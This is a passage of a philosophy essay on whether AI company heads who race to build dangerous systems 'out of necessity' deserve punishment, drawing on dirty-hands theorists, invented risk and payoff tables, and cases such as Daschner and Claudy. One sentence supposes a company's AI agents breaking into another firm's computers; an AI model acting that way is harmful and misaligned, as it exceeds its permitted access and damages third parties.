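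Zaibert defines punishment, roughly, as painful or unwelcome treatment that we inflict on someone because we think they did wrong. Courts punish people, but so do friends and families. On this definition, not every unwelcome consequence of doing wrong is a punishment. For example, a company head who compensates an injured customer isn't being punished, because the payment makes up for the customer's loss.

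### Deterrence, desert and communication

*Deterrent* theories justify punishment on the grounds that it prevents future wrongs, mainly by making people afraid to commit them. But if the leader was right to race, we should want him to race again in the same circumstances. A penalty that deterred him would leave the race to worse people.

Walzer hoped that a penalty would stop leaders from deciding too quickly that something terrible is necessary. That hope suits AI leaders, who have to guess at the risks. But if ten leaders claim necessity and four of them are right, a penalty heavy enough to stop the other six will probably stop some of the four as well. The penalty may still be worthwhile, depending on how much worse the replacements for the leaders it wrongly stops would be.

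A deeper objection, from Neil Levy's *Punishing the dirty* (2006), is that defending punishment purely as a deterrent removes the dilemma. If good consequences are enough to justify punishing the leader, it is hard to see why they weren't enough to justify what he did. But if they were, he did nothing wrong and never had dirty hands, and we are hurting an innocent man because it is useful.

This is a good objection to the view that only consequences matter. It doesn't apply to a more common view, that we may punish only people who deserve it, and should do so only when it does some good. On that view, the leader's act can still be wrong whatever its results. But anyone who holds that view has to show that the leader deserves punishment before counting deterrence as a reason to punish him.

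*Retributive* theories hold that a wrongdoer deserves to suffer in proportion to the wrong, whether or not any good comes of it. Walzer's "determinate penalty" for a "determinate crime" sounds retributive. But the leader did the wrong thing because it was also the right thing, and did it for good motives, so punishing him looks very much like punishing the innocent. This would break what *Faultless Guilt*, a 2016 article on criminal liability, calls the *fault principle*, which allows punishment only where someone is blameworthy and counts people as blameworthy only where they are at fault. The article says that perhaps no principle of criminal law is more canonical.

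According to *communicative* theories, we punish to tell the offender and everyone else that the act was wrong, and to ask him to repent and not do it again. If the wrong was justified, we would have to tell him that he did something terrible, that we are grateful, and that he should do it again if he must. Levy asks what punishment could also express "our honouring attitude."

In 2002 the Frankfurt police arrested a man who had kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy and wouldn't say where he was. Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy head of the force, ordered a subordinate to threaten the man with torture. He gave in at once, but the boy was already dead. A court convicted Daschner but treated him so leniently that the press called him "convicted but not punished" (Christina Nick, 2025, *Do Dirty-Handed Public Officials Owe Reparations?*). The court marked the wrong while acknowledging his reasons for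 it, a nuance Nick thinks is rare in public life. If the conviction conveyed the condemnation, it isn't obvious why any communicative theory of punishment would require a further burden.

Stephen de Wijze (2018), in *Punishing “Dirty Hands”*, complains that Walzer is vague about which theory of punishment he relies on. De Wijze finds all three in the 1973 article. Walzer is a retributivist when he matches the penalty to the crime, a communicative theorist when he wants the ruler's guilt expressed publicly, and a believer in deterrence when he wants to keep the stakes high. There is nothing wrong with combining the theories, as many systems of punishment do, but the combination helps Walzer only if at least one gives a reason to punish a person who acted for the best.

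### Levy's argument

Levy accepts more of Walzer's view than most critics do. He agrees that people sometimes have to do wrong in order to do right, that their hands are dirty afterwards, and that we should honour them. He rejects only the penalty. His argument against deserved punishment goes like this:

1. Doing wrong is different from deserving blame. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled it has done something bad but isn't to blame.
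2. We can blame someone for an act only if she could have done something else, or done nothing, and so avoided blame.
3. A person with dirty hands had no such option, because whatever she did would have violated an important moral value.
4. So she isn't to blame for the wrong.
5. Nobody deserves punishment without being to blame.
6. So she doesn't deserve punishment.

Levy calls the second step "the principle of the avoidability of blame." It is appealing because it rules out situations in which a person would be to blame whatever she did. If such situations existed, she could become guilty just by having the bad luck to face one.

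Levy's general view of punishment is more radical. His article *Less Blame, Less Crime?* argues that nobody deserves punishment, because luck affects everything we do. The argument about dirty hands doesn't depend on this, and would work even if every ordinary criminal deserved his sentence.

Tamar Meisels agrees with Levy but gives a simpler reason. Meisels argues that if an official acts in good faith and with proper caution, and risks her career to do what we would have wanted her to do, punishing her is "simply wrong" rather than an irony or a paradox.

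Meisels's argument depends on whether the people punishing a leader wanted him to do what he did. It works well for a politician who tortures a prisoner to save a city, since the citizens wanted him to save them. An AI leader can't assume that the public wanted him to race. Some people would want him to if they accepted his reasons, but many would rather that nobody raced, and most were never asked. Someone who never wanted him to race can hold him to account without punishing him for doing what she wanted.

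Levy's argument doesn't rely on what the public wanted. To resist it, a defender of Walzer has to show either that people can deserve punishment without blame or that the person with dirty hands could have avoided blame.

### De Wijze's three replies

De Wijze mostly tries to show that punishment doesn't require the usual kind of blame. He agrees with Levy that the standard theories fail, but thinks Levy gives up too early. Because dirty hands are an unusual kind of wrong, he thinks they may call for an unusual reason to punish, and he offers three such reasons.

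The first is *catharsis*. A person who has done something terrible for good reasons needs a way to acknowledge it publicly, do penance and become clean again. De Wijze compares this to therapy and draws on Stephen Garvey's account of atonement, in which an offender repents, apologizes, makes reparation and undergoes a penance. The victim can then forgive him, and the community can take him back. De Wijze thinks the penalty should be public if the person acted in a public role.

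Catharsis explains why a decent person might want a penalty, and why the penalty should end. But it is a much better reason to accept punishment than to impose it. A leader who feels no guilt has nothing to be relieved of, so the argument gives us no reason to punish the people who take their wrongs least seriously. Catharsis also serves the wrongdoer more than the victims. De Wijze says that the penance shows the victims that someone violated their rights, and it may, but this is a by-product of a process designed to restore the person who hurt them. If the victims would rather have money, information or a change of policy, catharsis gives them no claim to any of these.

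The timing of penance is also a problem. Walzer's politician orders the torture once, but a racing leader exposes people to danger every day he stays in the race. He can't become clean of a wrong he means to repeat tomorrow, so he would have to do his penance after he stops racing, or do it repeatedly.

De Wijze's second reason is *recognition of the evil suffered*, which he takes from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Moral theories tend to address only whether an act was right and leave out the person it hurt. Gaita thinks that the victim of an act suffers its evil, and that real remorse involves seeing the victim as a human being with a special dignity. De Wijze argues that punishment is the best way to show that we recognize this dignity. Doing so matters most when the victim is easy to dismiss, as Walzer's bomber is, or when a politician is so convinced of his cause that he no longer notices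 whom he is hurting.

Unlike the catharsis argument, this one puts the victim at the centre. Its weak point is the claim that punishment is the best way to recognize what someone has suffered. We can also do that by apologizing, telling the truth about it, or compensating them, and de Wijze has to explain why hurting the person responsible does it better. One answer is that words are easy to offer, especially for powerful people, and a burden shows the recognition is serious. That is a good reason for some burden, but a large payment to the victims is also a burden, and it does them more good than a prison sentence would.

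It is also less clear what there is to recognize in the case of a racing leader. If the harm never happens, most of the people he exposed to the risk won't suffer from it, and many won't know it existed. He still wronged them by acting as if he didn't need their agreement. A public admission would recognize that wrong precisely, and it is hard to see what punishment would add.

The third reason is *causal responsibility*. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called *agent-regret*, which a bystander won't, and we would think less of him if he felt nothing. Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, blinded himself and went into exile. De Wijze concludes that people can owe something for terrible things they brought about, even if they didn't intend them or tried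 hard to avoid them. A person with dirty hands knew what he was doing, so his connection to the harm is closer than the driver's.

The driver is a poor example for de Wijze's purpose, because hardly anyone thinks we should punish him. We expect him to be distressed, and perhaps to visit or help the family, but if he insisted on going to prison we would try to talk him out of it. Oedipus punished himself, but that doesn't show that anyone else had the right to punish him. These cases support the claim that people like the driver and Oedipus owe something, but not the claim that they should be punished.

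Nick uses almost the same idea to defend repair instead. She starts with Tony Honoré's *outcome responsibility*, the idea that the results of people's actions are theirs, whether deserved or not. If the wind carries a footballer's bad shot into the goal, he has still scored. David Miller adds that the result must have been foreseeable, and gives the example of a careful pedestrian who stumbles and knocks someone over. Everyone nearby should help the person up, but the pedestrian should do so first, although he did nothing wrong and nobody would say he should also pay a fine. Nick concludes that even a blameless official can owe something to the people his decision hurt.

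To justify punishment and not only repair, de Wijze has to reintroduce blame. In 2018 he writes that when hands are dirty, whoever is responsible is also blameworthy. If that is true, Levy is wrong. But the driver and Oedipus can't show that it is true, because they are responsible without being blameworthy. Causal responsibility therefore fails as a reply to Levy, and de Wijze's other two reasons show at most that a justified wrong needs a public acknowledgement that burdens the wrongdoer.

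### Deserved suffering and mercy

Zaibert suspects that the whole debate rests on too simple a picture of punishment. In *Rethinking Punishment* (2018), which de Wijze discusses at length, he argues that every punishment involves a conflict between the value of giving wrongdoers the suffering they deserve and the value of mercifully sparing them. Neither value cancels the other, so even a perfectly just sentence leaves something to regret. Zaibert thinks deterrent and retributive theorists both go wrong by recognizing only one kind of value and treating the rest as confusion.

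His main example is Captain Vere in Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*. Budd, a popular young sailor, strikes and accidentally kills a petty officer who has falsely accused him. Vere has Budd hanged and is troubled by it for the rest of his life. De Wijze reads the hanging as justified, given a captain's duties, but also as a grave injustice. He accepts Zaibert's picture, except that he thinks a punishment must reach some threshold of seriousness before it dirties the punisher's hands. Otherwise even the most trivial punishment would count, everyone would have dirty hands all the time, and the idea would lose its use.

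If Zaibert is right, it is less strange to honour and punish a person for the same act. We are used to thinking that a thief deserves prison and that there is also some reason to let him go. We could likewise think that a leader deserves a penalty and that his reasons are grounds for reducing it, perhaps to almost nothing. This is one way to understand what the court did with Daschner.

But Zaibert's conflict arises only when someone deserves to suffer, and Levy argues that a person with dirty hands doesn't. Mercy can reduce a deserved penalty, but it can't explain why the penalty is deserved. So Zaibert helps Walzer answer the objection that honour and punishment can't go together, but doesn't answer Levy's argument.

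### When each company cites the others

Levy's third step is that the person with dirty hands had no way to avoid blame. In *Punishing Atypical Dirty Hand*, Fausto Corvino (2015) thinks that we should consider the events that made a choice between two evils inevitable, and shouldn't assume that everyone with dirty hands deserves the same punishment. He argues that defenders of punishment overlook the difference between dilemmas that nobody could have escaped and dilemmas that a *collective action problem* creates. In such a problem, everyone would be better off if they all cooperated, but each person, acting alone, has reason not to.

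Corvino's distinction fits the AI race well. Each company says that it must race because the others are racing. Imagine just two companies, A and B, whose leaders care only about avoiding catastrophe and agree on the risks. The risk is highest when only one company races, because nobody is then strong enough to keep the winner in check. These figures are invented:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
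| **A slows down** | 5% | 25% |
| **A races** | 25% | 20% |

If B is going to race, A does less harm by racing too, since that lowers the risk from 25% to 20%. The same is true of B if A is going to race. Each leader can truthfully say he did the best thing available, given what the other was doing, but together they have made the risk four times as high as it needed to be.

If B slows down, A should slow down too, because racing would then raise the risk from 5% to 25%. This means the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma, though many people would call it one, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Leaders who really want to avoid catastrophe would both slow down if each could be sure the other would, so they race because they lack that assurance. A leader who would go on racing even with it must want something besides safety, such as profit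 or the glory of winning, and so isn't racing out of necessity.

Levy considers each leader separately, and separately neither had a good option, but together they did. It would be odd if nobody could be blamed for missing it just because there were two of them. But it would also be unfair to blame them equally regardless of what each had done to reach it. Suppose A offers to slow down as soon as outsiders can verify that B is slowing too, and B refuses. Both then race, and the risk is 20% for the same two reasons as before. Unlike B, A has done what he could. B can't use A's racing as an excuse, because A would have slowed down if B had agreed.

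In a race like this, we should blame leaders less for racing than for what they did about the conditions that made racing seem necessary. Amodei's September plan for a joint slowdown resembles A's offer. It would count in his favour if he would accept a workable agreement, even if Anthropic lost its lead as a result. A leader who would refuse such an agreement, or who worked to prevent one, would deserve blame even though racing was his best option once efforts to reach an agreement had failed.

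The real race is harder to judge than this one because it has more than two competitors, some of them in countries that don't trust each other, and an agreement to slow down may be impossible to verify. If nobody could have arranged a slowdown, the dilemma is closer to inescapable, and Levy's argument regains its force.

### Could the leader have avoided blame?

Levy had elected representatives in mind, and we might blame a politician whether he dirties his hands or refuses to. A company head has no elected office to abandon. He could have declined to start the company, and he can resign now. If nobody could blame him for staying out, he had a blameless option, which Levy says a person with dirty hands lacks.

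Zaibert rejects Walzer's claim that ordinary people have a right to avoid positions where they might have to do terrible things. In his view, someone has something like a duty to stay out of such a position if he has no good reason to take it, but something like a duty to take it if that is the only way to prevent something worse. If he refuses in the second case, he may be as open to criticism as a politician who refuses. On this view, an AI leader whose estimates are right may have had no innocent option, in which case Levy's premise applies to him after all.

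Zaibert's historical examples show how much the possibility of leaving matters. Adam Czerniakow and Chaim Rumkowski were Jewish prisoners whom the Nazis put in charge of the Warsaw and Lodz ghettos. Czerniakow killed himself when the Nazis ordered him to help deport children to their deaths. Rumkowski cooperated and claimed he was saving as many people as he could. Zaibert refuses to say which of them acted less badly. These men lacked a blameless option, if anyone ever has. An AI leader who says he has no choice means that he dislikes what he expects to happen if he leaves. He may be right to dislike it, but he can leave safely and comfortably, as people in his position do.

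The difference also affects whether he acts voluntarily, and most philosophers think blame requires voluntary action. Nick compares several accounts. Serena Olsaretti holds that people act involuntarily when they do something because they have no acceptable alternative, and she counts an alternative as unacceptable when it would leave their basic needs unmet. Alan Wertheimer objects that a patient who will die without surgery has no acceptable alternative either, yet we regard her consent as voluntary. Williams thought people are unfree when someone else deliberately limits their choices to make them serve his purposes. Nick finds that this account doesn't help to hold most people with dirty hands responsible, because someone like Walzer's bomber has drawn them into his plans.

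An AI leader seems to act voluntarily on all of these accounts, unless we stretch "acceptable" to cover the safety of the whole world. His own basic needs are secure. His rivals limit his choices, but only by pursuing their own goals, and most of them would be glad if he quit. So he can't easily say that the race compels him.

None of this proves that he is to blame, because Levy's principle states only a necessary condition for blame. Nick describes a woman who breaks into a stranger's house and takes medical supplies to save someone else's life. Even if she could have stayed at home without blame, it would be strange to blame her for going. The leader's freedom to leave removes one of his defences, but if racing really is the best thing available and he does it for that reason, then by Meisels's simpler thought he is still not to blame for the racing itself.

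It does open other parts of his conduct to blame. He may be to blame for entering the race carelessly, just as the man who breaks down his neighbour's door is to blame for starting the fire. He may also be to blame for rejecting a workable agreement to slow down, or for going faster than his own argument requires. Punishing him for these ordinary faults needs no special theory, because the deterrent, retributive and communicative theories all apply.

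The more necessity justifies what a leader does, the weaker the case for punishing him. Walzer wanted a penalty for the wrong that remains even when a leader makes no mistakes. Levy and Meisels have the better argument about imposed punishment, but they haven't shown that the leader owes nothing.

### Repair, forgiveness and suspicion

Levy still thinks society should confront what happened and compensate the people it wronged, in the name of everyone responsible, which "in the final analysis" means all of us. In a democracy, he argues, officials who use dirty means for our benefit and have no better alternative "are not blameworthy, any more than we are." De Wijze finds this too vague because Levy doesn't say what confronting the events would involve, or what compensation a tortured terrorist should get.

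Levy's proposal suits elected officials better than company heads. When a government tortures someone to protect its citizens, it is fair to ask the citizens to help pay the compensation. If an AI company endangers people who never authorized it to, and the public then pays the compensation, the victims pay part of it themselves while the investors keep their profits. It seems fairer for the company and the people who grew rich from it to pay first.

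Nick's proposal comes closer to this. She argues that dirty-handed officials, or the institutions they act for, should make reparations to the people they hurt. She grants that people who benefited may owe something too, but points out that officials took on their roles knowing they would face hard choices, and had a good deal of freedom in making them. Both points are at least as true of AI leaders. In her view, punishment is aimed mainly at the offender and reparations at the victims, although a punishment might sometimes serve as reparation. She takes no position on whether officials should also be punished.

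Her main example is from Northern Ireland. In July 1972 three car bombs killed nine people in the village of Claudy. The police suspected a Catholic priest, James Chesney, of involvement. According to a 2010 report by the Police Ombudsman, a British cabinet minister, a cardinal and the chief of police secretly agreed to move him across the border without questioning him. Arresting a priest might have made one of the worst years of the conflict even worse, so Nick treats the cover-up as a possible case of dirty hands. Chesney and all three men were dead by the time the report came out. The government said it was "profoundly sorry" but didn't clearly accept responsibility. The families received money only after a long legal fight, in a confidential settlement with no admission of liability.

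No one could have punished the three officials by then, but the institutions they worked for still existed and could have done much better. Nick thinks the institutions should have worked out the reparations with the families and offered them a proper apology as well as money. She counts telling the truth as a form of reparation, because a cover-up denies victims the standing to be believed about what happened to them. She also thinks officials should reveal what they did as soon as revealing it would no longer defeat the purpose that justified their actions.

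Nick hopes that reparations will also change the official. To work out what he owes, he has to learn what he did to his victims, which should keep him from getting used to having dirty hands. She doubts that he would learn this from punishment, and cites evidence that prison doesn't by itself reduce reoffending. That evidence concerns ordinary offenders, so we can infer little about executives from it. Her argument for reparations is more persuasive, though a leader who can hand the matter to his company's lawyers and insurers may learn nothing from reparations either.

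In the AI race, Nick's proposal works best for people whom an accident has already hurt. A company whose agents break into another firm's computers can pay for the damage and explain how it happened. The proposal works less well for the much larger number of people who have only been put at risk. They have lost nothing that money could replace, and if the catastrophe comes, there may be nobody left to pay or be paid. The leader therefore has to give them now whatever he owes them. The most suitable things to give are information about the danger and a say in what happens next, which he denied them by going ahead without asking. Under Nick's rule about secrecy, he could publish his risk estimates today, leaving out only details that would help rivals or attackers.

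Cristina Roadevin (2019), in *To Punish or to Forgive?*, agrees with Levy that people with dirty hands do wrong through no fault of their own, but she thinks citizens can't simply condone what they did. She proposes *no-fault responsibility*, which holds people to obligations without blaming them, and *no-fault forgiveness*, which expresses disapproval of the act while recognizing the good in it. Many people would feel this way about Daschner. Her proposal also addresses the worry that, on Levy's view, nobody has to do anything if nobody is to blame.

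It is less clear who could forgive an AI leader. P. E. Digeser's *Political Forgiveness* treats forgiveness as something victims do when they release a wrongdoer from a moral debt, as a creditor cancels a loan. If that is right, commentators and politicians can't forgive a leader on behalf of the people he endangers. Those people can't sensibly forgive him either while he is still endangering them, and they would first need to know what he had exposed them to.

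Digeser also doubts that dirty hands call for forgiveness. In *Forgiveness and Politics* (1998), he warns that forgiveness would make it too easy for politicians to present immoral acts as necessary. He recommends that citizens keep their distance and treat what the government does with suspicion. The warning applies more strongly to AI companies, because a politician usually claims necessity for one decision, while a racing leader claims it for every new model. If people routinely forgive him for the last model, he has less reason to check whether the next one is necessary. Suspicion alone does him little harm, but it means he has to show each time that the reasons he gave for racing still hold.

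## Is accepting punishment more than a symbol?

A leader can't reassure suspicious citizens by saying that he feels terrible, but he may have little else to offer. Walzer found nobody to impose the penalty he called for, so a critic can say that in practice the leader only has to admit his guilt and look unhappy about it before carrying on.

Walzer made much the same complaint about Weber's suffering hero, who sets his own penalty. He added that only the hero's capacity for suffering limits his crimes, when ours should. On Weber's view, a company head could go on endangering people for as long as he could bear the private anguish.

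### Confession and anguish

AI leaders already speak gravely about the danger of what they build, but their warnings are confessions only if they also say that they are wronging the people they endanger. Even a real confession would be hard to interpret. Boris Litvin (2011), in *The Problem of Dirty Hands: Can Public Guilt Produce Public Awareness?*, asks how citizens could tell a politician's genuine guilt from another manoeuvre, since by Walzer's own account politicians work among people who lie to win. In Molière's play *Tartuffe*, the son of the house accuses Tartuffe, a fraud who poses as a holy man, and Tartuffe agrees that he is wicked and worthless. The father takes this for humility and offers Tartuffe his fortune. Tillyris (2015), in *The Virtue of Vice*, points out that the confession is true and still part of the performance.

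Litvin thinks a confession can do some good even when we can't trust it, because it may lead citizens to examine their own moral commitments. Similarly, people who hear the head of an AI company admit that he is endangering them without their permission learn something they can act on, whether or not he is sorry. That is a good reason to want the admission, but he incurs no penalty by making it.

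The political theorist Demetris Tillyris doubts that we should want anguish from leaders at all. His *Dirty Hands and Suffering* (2019) attacks what he calls the "no pain, no gain" hypothesis, that good politicians must suffer over the wrongs they do. His model is Hoederer, the Communist leader in Sartre's play, who says that he lies when he must and isn't troubled by it. Hoederer understands the harm his choices do. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire called this guilty knowledge, which is different from guilty feelings. Tillyris also cites Churchill, who wrote of the "inward excitement" of weighing terrible things against each other. Tillyris thinks philosophers expect such men to be in pain because they have inherited from Plato the unproven idea that a healthy mind is free of conflict.

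He also has a practical worry that if politics keeps hurting people who have consciences, they may grow numb or leave. He quotes Tim Farron, who resigned as leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats because he felt torn between living as a faithful Christian and leading a party.

Tillyris is persuasive that we can learn little from a leader's feelings. A leader who lies awake before every product launch may do as much harm as one who sleeps well. But Walzer's penalty doesn't have to involve anguish, since a leader can pay a fine calmly. If we can learn so little from feelings, we have more reason to look at what a leader gives up.

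Excitement is also a more worrying sign than Tillyris allows. In *Seductions of Power*, Hall (2026) recalls Weber's warning that power can give a politician the intoxicating sense of holding "the spokes of the wheel of history," and that this vanity makes him too ready to use his power. Someone who believes he is deciding the future of humanity is especially vulnerable to that temptation.

### Can a penalty make him clean?

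Walzer also promised that a politician who accepted his punishment would have clean hands again. In an article on Machiavelli, *‘Learning how not to be good’*, Tillyris (2015) argues that this misunderstands political life. He follows Walzer's candidate past election day, when the candidate must decide whether to honour his deal with the ward boss, and then whether to make another one before the next election. Each new deal takes away less of his innocence than the first did, and he risks more by refusing because he now has an office to lose. He will probably get used to dealing. A ceremony that restored his innocence after the first deal would treat a normal part of his career as a single lapse.

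A racing leader also repeats his wrong. That is a good reason not to promise him clean hands, but it hardly justifies sparing him punishment. If repetition makes each wrong feel smaller, he has even more need of a punishment that stays equally severe.

Tillyris also argues that losing office is the only penalty that would mean much to a politician, and that it would be odd for someone who dirtied his hands to win office to give it up straight away. Even if Tillyris is right about politicians, the head of a leading AI company may also have a fortune, a large stake in the company and unusual control over it. He could lose part of any of these and still run the company.

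### Clean gloves

Some philosophers think leaders should keep quiet about their wrongdoing. Richard Bellamy (2010), in *Dirty Hands and Clean Gloves*, argues that politicians will always fall short of the ideals of liberal democracy, because political conflict never ends. He thinks the ideals are still worth having, but citizens might give up on them if they saw how often their representatives fall short, so politicians should hide their dirty hands. Tillyris adds that a politician's rivals will exploit an honest confession.

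Dennis Thompson had already answered this kind of argument in *Political Ethics and Public Office* (1987). A politician who hides what he did commits a second wrong by preventing citizens from holding him to account, so he has "doubly dirty hands." According to Nick's *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies* (2019), Thompson also thinks that citizens who approve of an official's act are as responsible for it as he is, but that an official who acts in secret bears the responsibility alone. Nick thinks this lets citizens off too lightly, since many of them are happy not to know.

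An act's value can still depend partly on secrecy. Nick mentions Prime Minister John Major's secret contact with the IRA, which leaked in 1993. The contact was part of an attempt to end the violence in Northern Ireland, and publicity might have wrecked that attempt. An AI company may likewise need to keep some technical details secret.

But Bellamy's argument gives a company head no reason to hide the danger, because Bellamy wants to protect people's faith in democracy, and playing down the risk protects their faith in the company instead. Thompson's objection applies fully to a company head who does this. People's main complaint against a racing leader is that he never asked them. If he also hides what he is exposing them to, he makes it harder for them to object, and he can't later say that society accepted the risk.

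Concealment also distorts any penalty that follows. Arthur Harris commanded the British bombing of German cities, and after the war Britain declined to honour him as it honoured other commanders. Walzer treats this as a kind of atonement. Tillyris replies that the government had publicly denied killing civilians on purpose, when polls found that at least 46% of the population opposed such bombing. Churchill, who shared the responsibility, distanced himself from the policy, and Harris, who defended it openly, became a convenient scapegoat. Tillyris is right that this wasn't atonement. The people who authorised the bombing admitted nothing and went unpunished, and nobody told the public why Harris was not honoured.

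### What does a burden add to an apology?

Suppose instead that a leader admits openly that he is wronging people. He may still owe them something more than words, for two reasons.

Bearing a penalty helps to show that a rule still stands. Most people accept that nobody may expose strangers to grave danger without asking them. If one company head breaks this rule, apologizes and grows rich, the next can cite him as a precedent. After enough apologies of this kind, leaders will still mention the rule but break it anyway. A penalty makes the precedent less attractive to follow. If the leader accepts the penalty willingly, he also concedes that the rule binds him, even though he had the best reasons for breaking it.

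Walzer compared dirty hands with civil disobedience, and writers on civil disobedience have examined why someone would accept a penalty for doing what he believes is right. In his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), Martin Luther King Jr. wrote that someone who breaks an unjust law must do it openly and "with a willingness to accept the penalty." He argued that a person who accepts jail to wake the conscience of the community shows the highest respect for law. John Rawls argued similarly in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a protester who breaks one law but accepts the legal consequences shows that he is faithful to law in general. Accepting them also gives the majority some evidence that he is sincere.

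Candice Delmas (2018), in *A Duty to Resist*, rejects the requirement to accept punishment, arguing that people may sometimes resist injustice covertly and evade punishment for it. Americans who hid fugitive slaves, for example, would have helped nobody by turning themselves in, and they owed no loyalty to the law they broke.

Delmas seems right about such cases, but her argument doesn't excuse a racing leader. The rule he breaks is a good one, and he presumably wants other people to keep it. Accepting punishment needn't stop him from doing what he thinks necessary. The public also has more reason to doubt his motives than King's, because a company head may gain a great deal by racing, while a protester who goes to jail has usually gained little for himself by breaking the law.

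The comparison is also weaker because racing may break no law, in which case accepting a penalty can't show fidelity to law. It could still show respect for something close to law, the public's right to decide what dangers it will live with. By letting other people set his penalty, the leader gives back a little of the say he denied them, which he can't do by choosing the penalty himself. King's opponents set his penalty, and they had no wish to make it easy for him.

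### Whom would a penalty stop?

The other reason for a burden, which Walzer himself gives, is that it can make leaders more hesitant to break the rule. An example with invented numbers shows to what extent this works.

Two leaders would each gain 10 units of money, power and fame from racing. The first also assigns 30 units to averting the harm he thinks he will avert. The second assigns only 2 to this, because he doesn't much care or doesn't really believe he will avert any. Both tell the public that they race out of necessity. A third leader is as sincere as the first, but his estimates are wrong and his racing makes disaster more likely. The last two columns show what racing is worth to each leader after the penalty.

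| Leader | Private gain | Value he puts on harm averted | With a certain penalty of 15 | With a 10% chance of that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and right | 10 | 30 | 25 | 38.5 |
| Mostly self-interested | 10 | 2 | −3 | 10.5 |
| Sincere but mistaken | 10 | 30 | 25 | 38.5 |

A penalty of 15 that is sure to be imposed stops only the self-interested leader. It exceeds the private gain from racing by 5 units, so a leader will race only if he values averting the harm he expects at more than 5 units. It is useful to know whether someone who claims necessity meets that condition. Bernard Williams (1981), in *Politics and Moral Character*, observed that ruthlessness and self-enrichment often go together in rulers, though not always.

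The screen fails if leaders expect to escape punishment. At a 10% chance of enforcement, the expected penalty is 1.5 units, and all three race. The penalty would have to be more than 120 units to stop the self-interested leader at those odds, eight times as heavy for the same wrong. Walzer wanted a penalty that fits the crime, and a penalty doesn't fit if it makes up for lax enforcement by ruining the few people who are caught.

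It also fails if the private gain is large. If each leader stood to gain 100 units instead of 10, a guaranteed penalty of 15 would stop nobody. A founder's shares may be worth billions, so we might learn nothing about him from a fine that would ruin an ordinary person.

Even a certain and heavy penalty can't distinguish the mistaken leader from the first leader, because he acts on the 30 units of harm he believes he is averting and so races whenever the first leader does. The penalty tests his motives rather than his judgement. It might prompt him to check his figures, since nobody wants to bear 15 units of harm for making things worse, but he won't see the need if he has no doubts. Hugo, the young idealist in Sartre's play, would also pass this test easily, though Hoederer tells him that he loves only principles and wants to blow the world up rather than change it. Camus's assassins go willingly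 to the scaffold, which proves that they are sincere but not that they were right to kill.

In criticizing the whole theory of dirty hands, Hall quotes the political theorist Judith Shklar, who noted that necessity is the usual excuse for terrible public acts and asked how genuine the necessities are. A leader's readiness to accept punishment doesn't show whether the necessity was genuine. Outsiders would have to examine his estimates to find out.

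A penalty also shouldn't become a fee. A leader who knows that the penalty for racing is 15 units may decide that accepting it gives him the right to race, as some drivers treat parking fines as the price of parking. He would then race only when he had a strong enough reason, which is the purpose of the screen, but he would no longer think of racing as a wrong, so the screen can't replace the admission.

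### When only the scrupulous pay

Without an enforcer, a leader is punished only if he volunteers. Those most likely to volunteer take the wrong seriously, and they are also the people we would most want in charge if someone is going to race. The self-interested leader in the example goes unpunished and keeps his 12 units.

Accepting punishment could make the race more dangerous. If the punishment takes something the company needs, such as money for computing power or safety research, a scrupulous leader is more likely to lose to a less careful rival. He entered the race to prevent that outcome, which he believes would be a disaster.

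He can avoid this by giving up his own wealth or privileges, but then the penalty may change who takes the job. Suppose an honest leader would accept the 15-unit penalty and values the harm he expects to avert at 4 units. Racing would leave him 1 unit worse off, so he quits. A leader who values that harm at only 2 units stays, because he doesn't intend to accept the penalty. Tillyris feared that painful guilt would drive decent people out of politics, and a voluntary penalty could do the same in AI companies. The effect is smaller for leaders who think a great deal depends on them. The leader in the original example would still be 25 units ahead after the penalty.

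The obvious remedy is to impose the same penalty on everyone who races, whether or not they feel guilty, but that requires someone with the power to impose it.

In the meantime, the danger of losing to worse people may be a good reason for a leader not to slow down alone, but it is no reason to refuse a penalty that falls on him personally and doesn't slow the company down. A leader who says he would gladly accept the penalty if his competitors did too is therefore making a weak excuse, unless he really would quit rather than accept it. And if such a modest sacrifice would make him quit, he can't think his staying matters much.

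### Five conditions

A burden is more than a symbol, and counts as accepting punishment in Walzer's sense, if it meets five conditions.

1. **A named wrong.** The leader says what he did and to whom. "I exposed you to this danger without asking you" is an admission, and "AI is dangerous" isn't.
2. **A real cost.** He ends up with less of something he cares about. For a very rich man, this rules out most sums of money that sound large to other people.
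3. **A price set by someone else.** He may propose a penalty, but people who don't answer to him decide whether it is enough.
4. **No offsetting reward.** Nobody pays him back, in money or in admiration. Hall finds a streak of "political martyrdom" in the theory of dirty hands, which presents politicians as courageous people who ruin themselves for the rest of us. If the self-interested leader enjoyed being a martyr enough to value it at 5 units, the penalty of 15 would really cost him 10, and he would race after all.
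5. **Public acknowledgement.** The people he wronged can find out that he paid and what he paid for. A company head who quietly gave away half his fortune to ease his conscience would have borne a real cost, but they would have no way of knowing that he thought he owed them anything.

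## Who could punish an AI leader, and when?

Someone other than the leader has to set his penalty, and Walzer could think of only one authority, "the priest and the confessional." A priest can assign a penance that comes to an end. But he has no power over a leader who doesn't come to confession, and because he hears confessions in secret, the people an AI leader endangers would never learn that the leader had admitted anything.

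In *Chaos and Rules*, the legal scholar Oren Gross (2003) describes a more public authority. He wrote the article after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when lawyers were arguing about what governments may do in an emergency. Some held that officials must obey the ordinary law even then, but Gross thinks officials who face a catastrophe will ignore this advice. Others wanted to adapt the law to the emergency, but he argues that such changes tend to outlast the crisis. His *extra-legal measures model* leaves the law as it is. In an extreme case an official may break it to protect the public, but she must then disclose what she did and let the public decide what happens to her.

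Gross illustrates the model with a bomb in a shopping mall. Torture would stay illegal in all circumstances. An officer who tortured a suspect to find the bomb would have to say so openly and give her reasons. The public could then reject what she did, and she might lose her job or face a lawsuit or criminal charges. Or the public could ratify the act, for example if a legislature passed a law to protect her or prosecutors declined to charge her. If the public decided nothing, she would remain liable.

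Gross distinguishes two questions that people tend to confuse. The "obvious question" is what to do. The "tragic question," a term he takes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is whether any of the options is free from serious wrongdoing. The official has to answer both, but the public makes the final judgment. Since she can't be sure how it will judge, she has a reason to hold back unless a great deal is at stake, which is the effect Walzer wanted a penalty to have.

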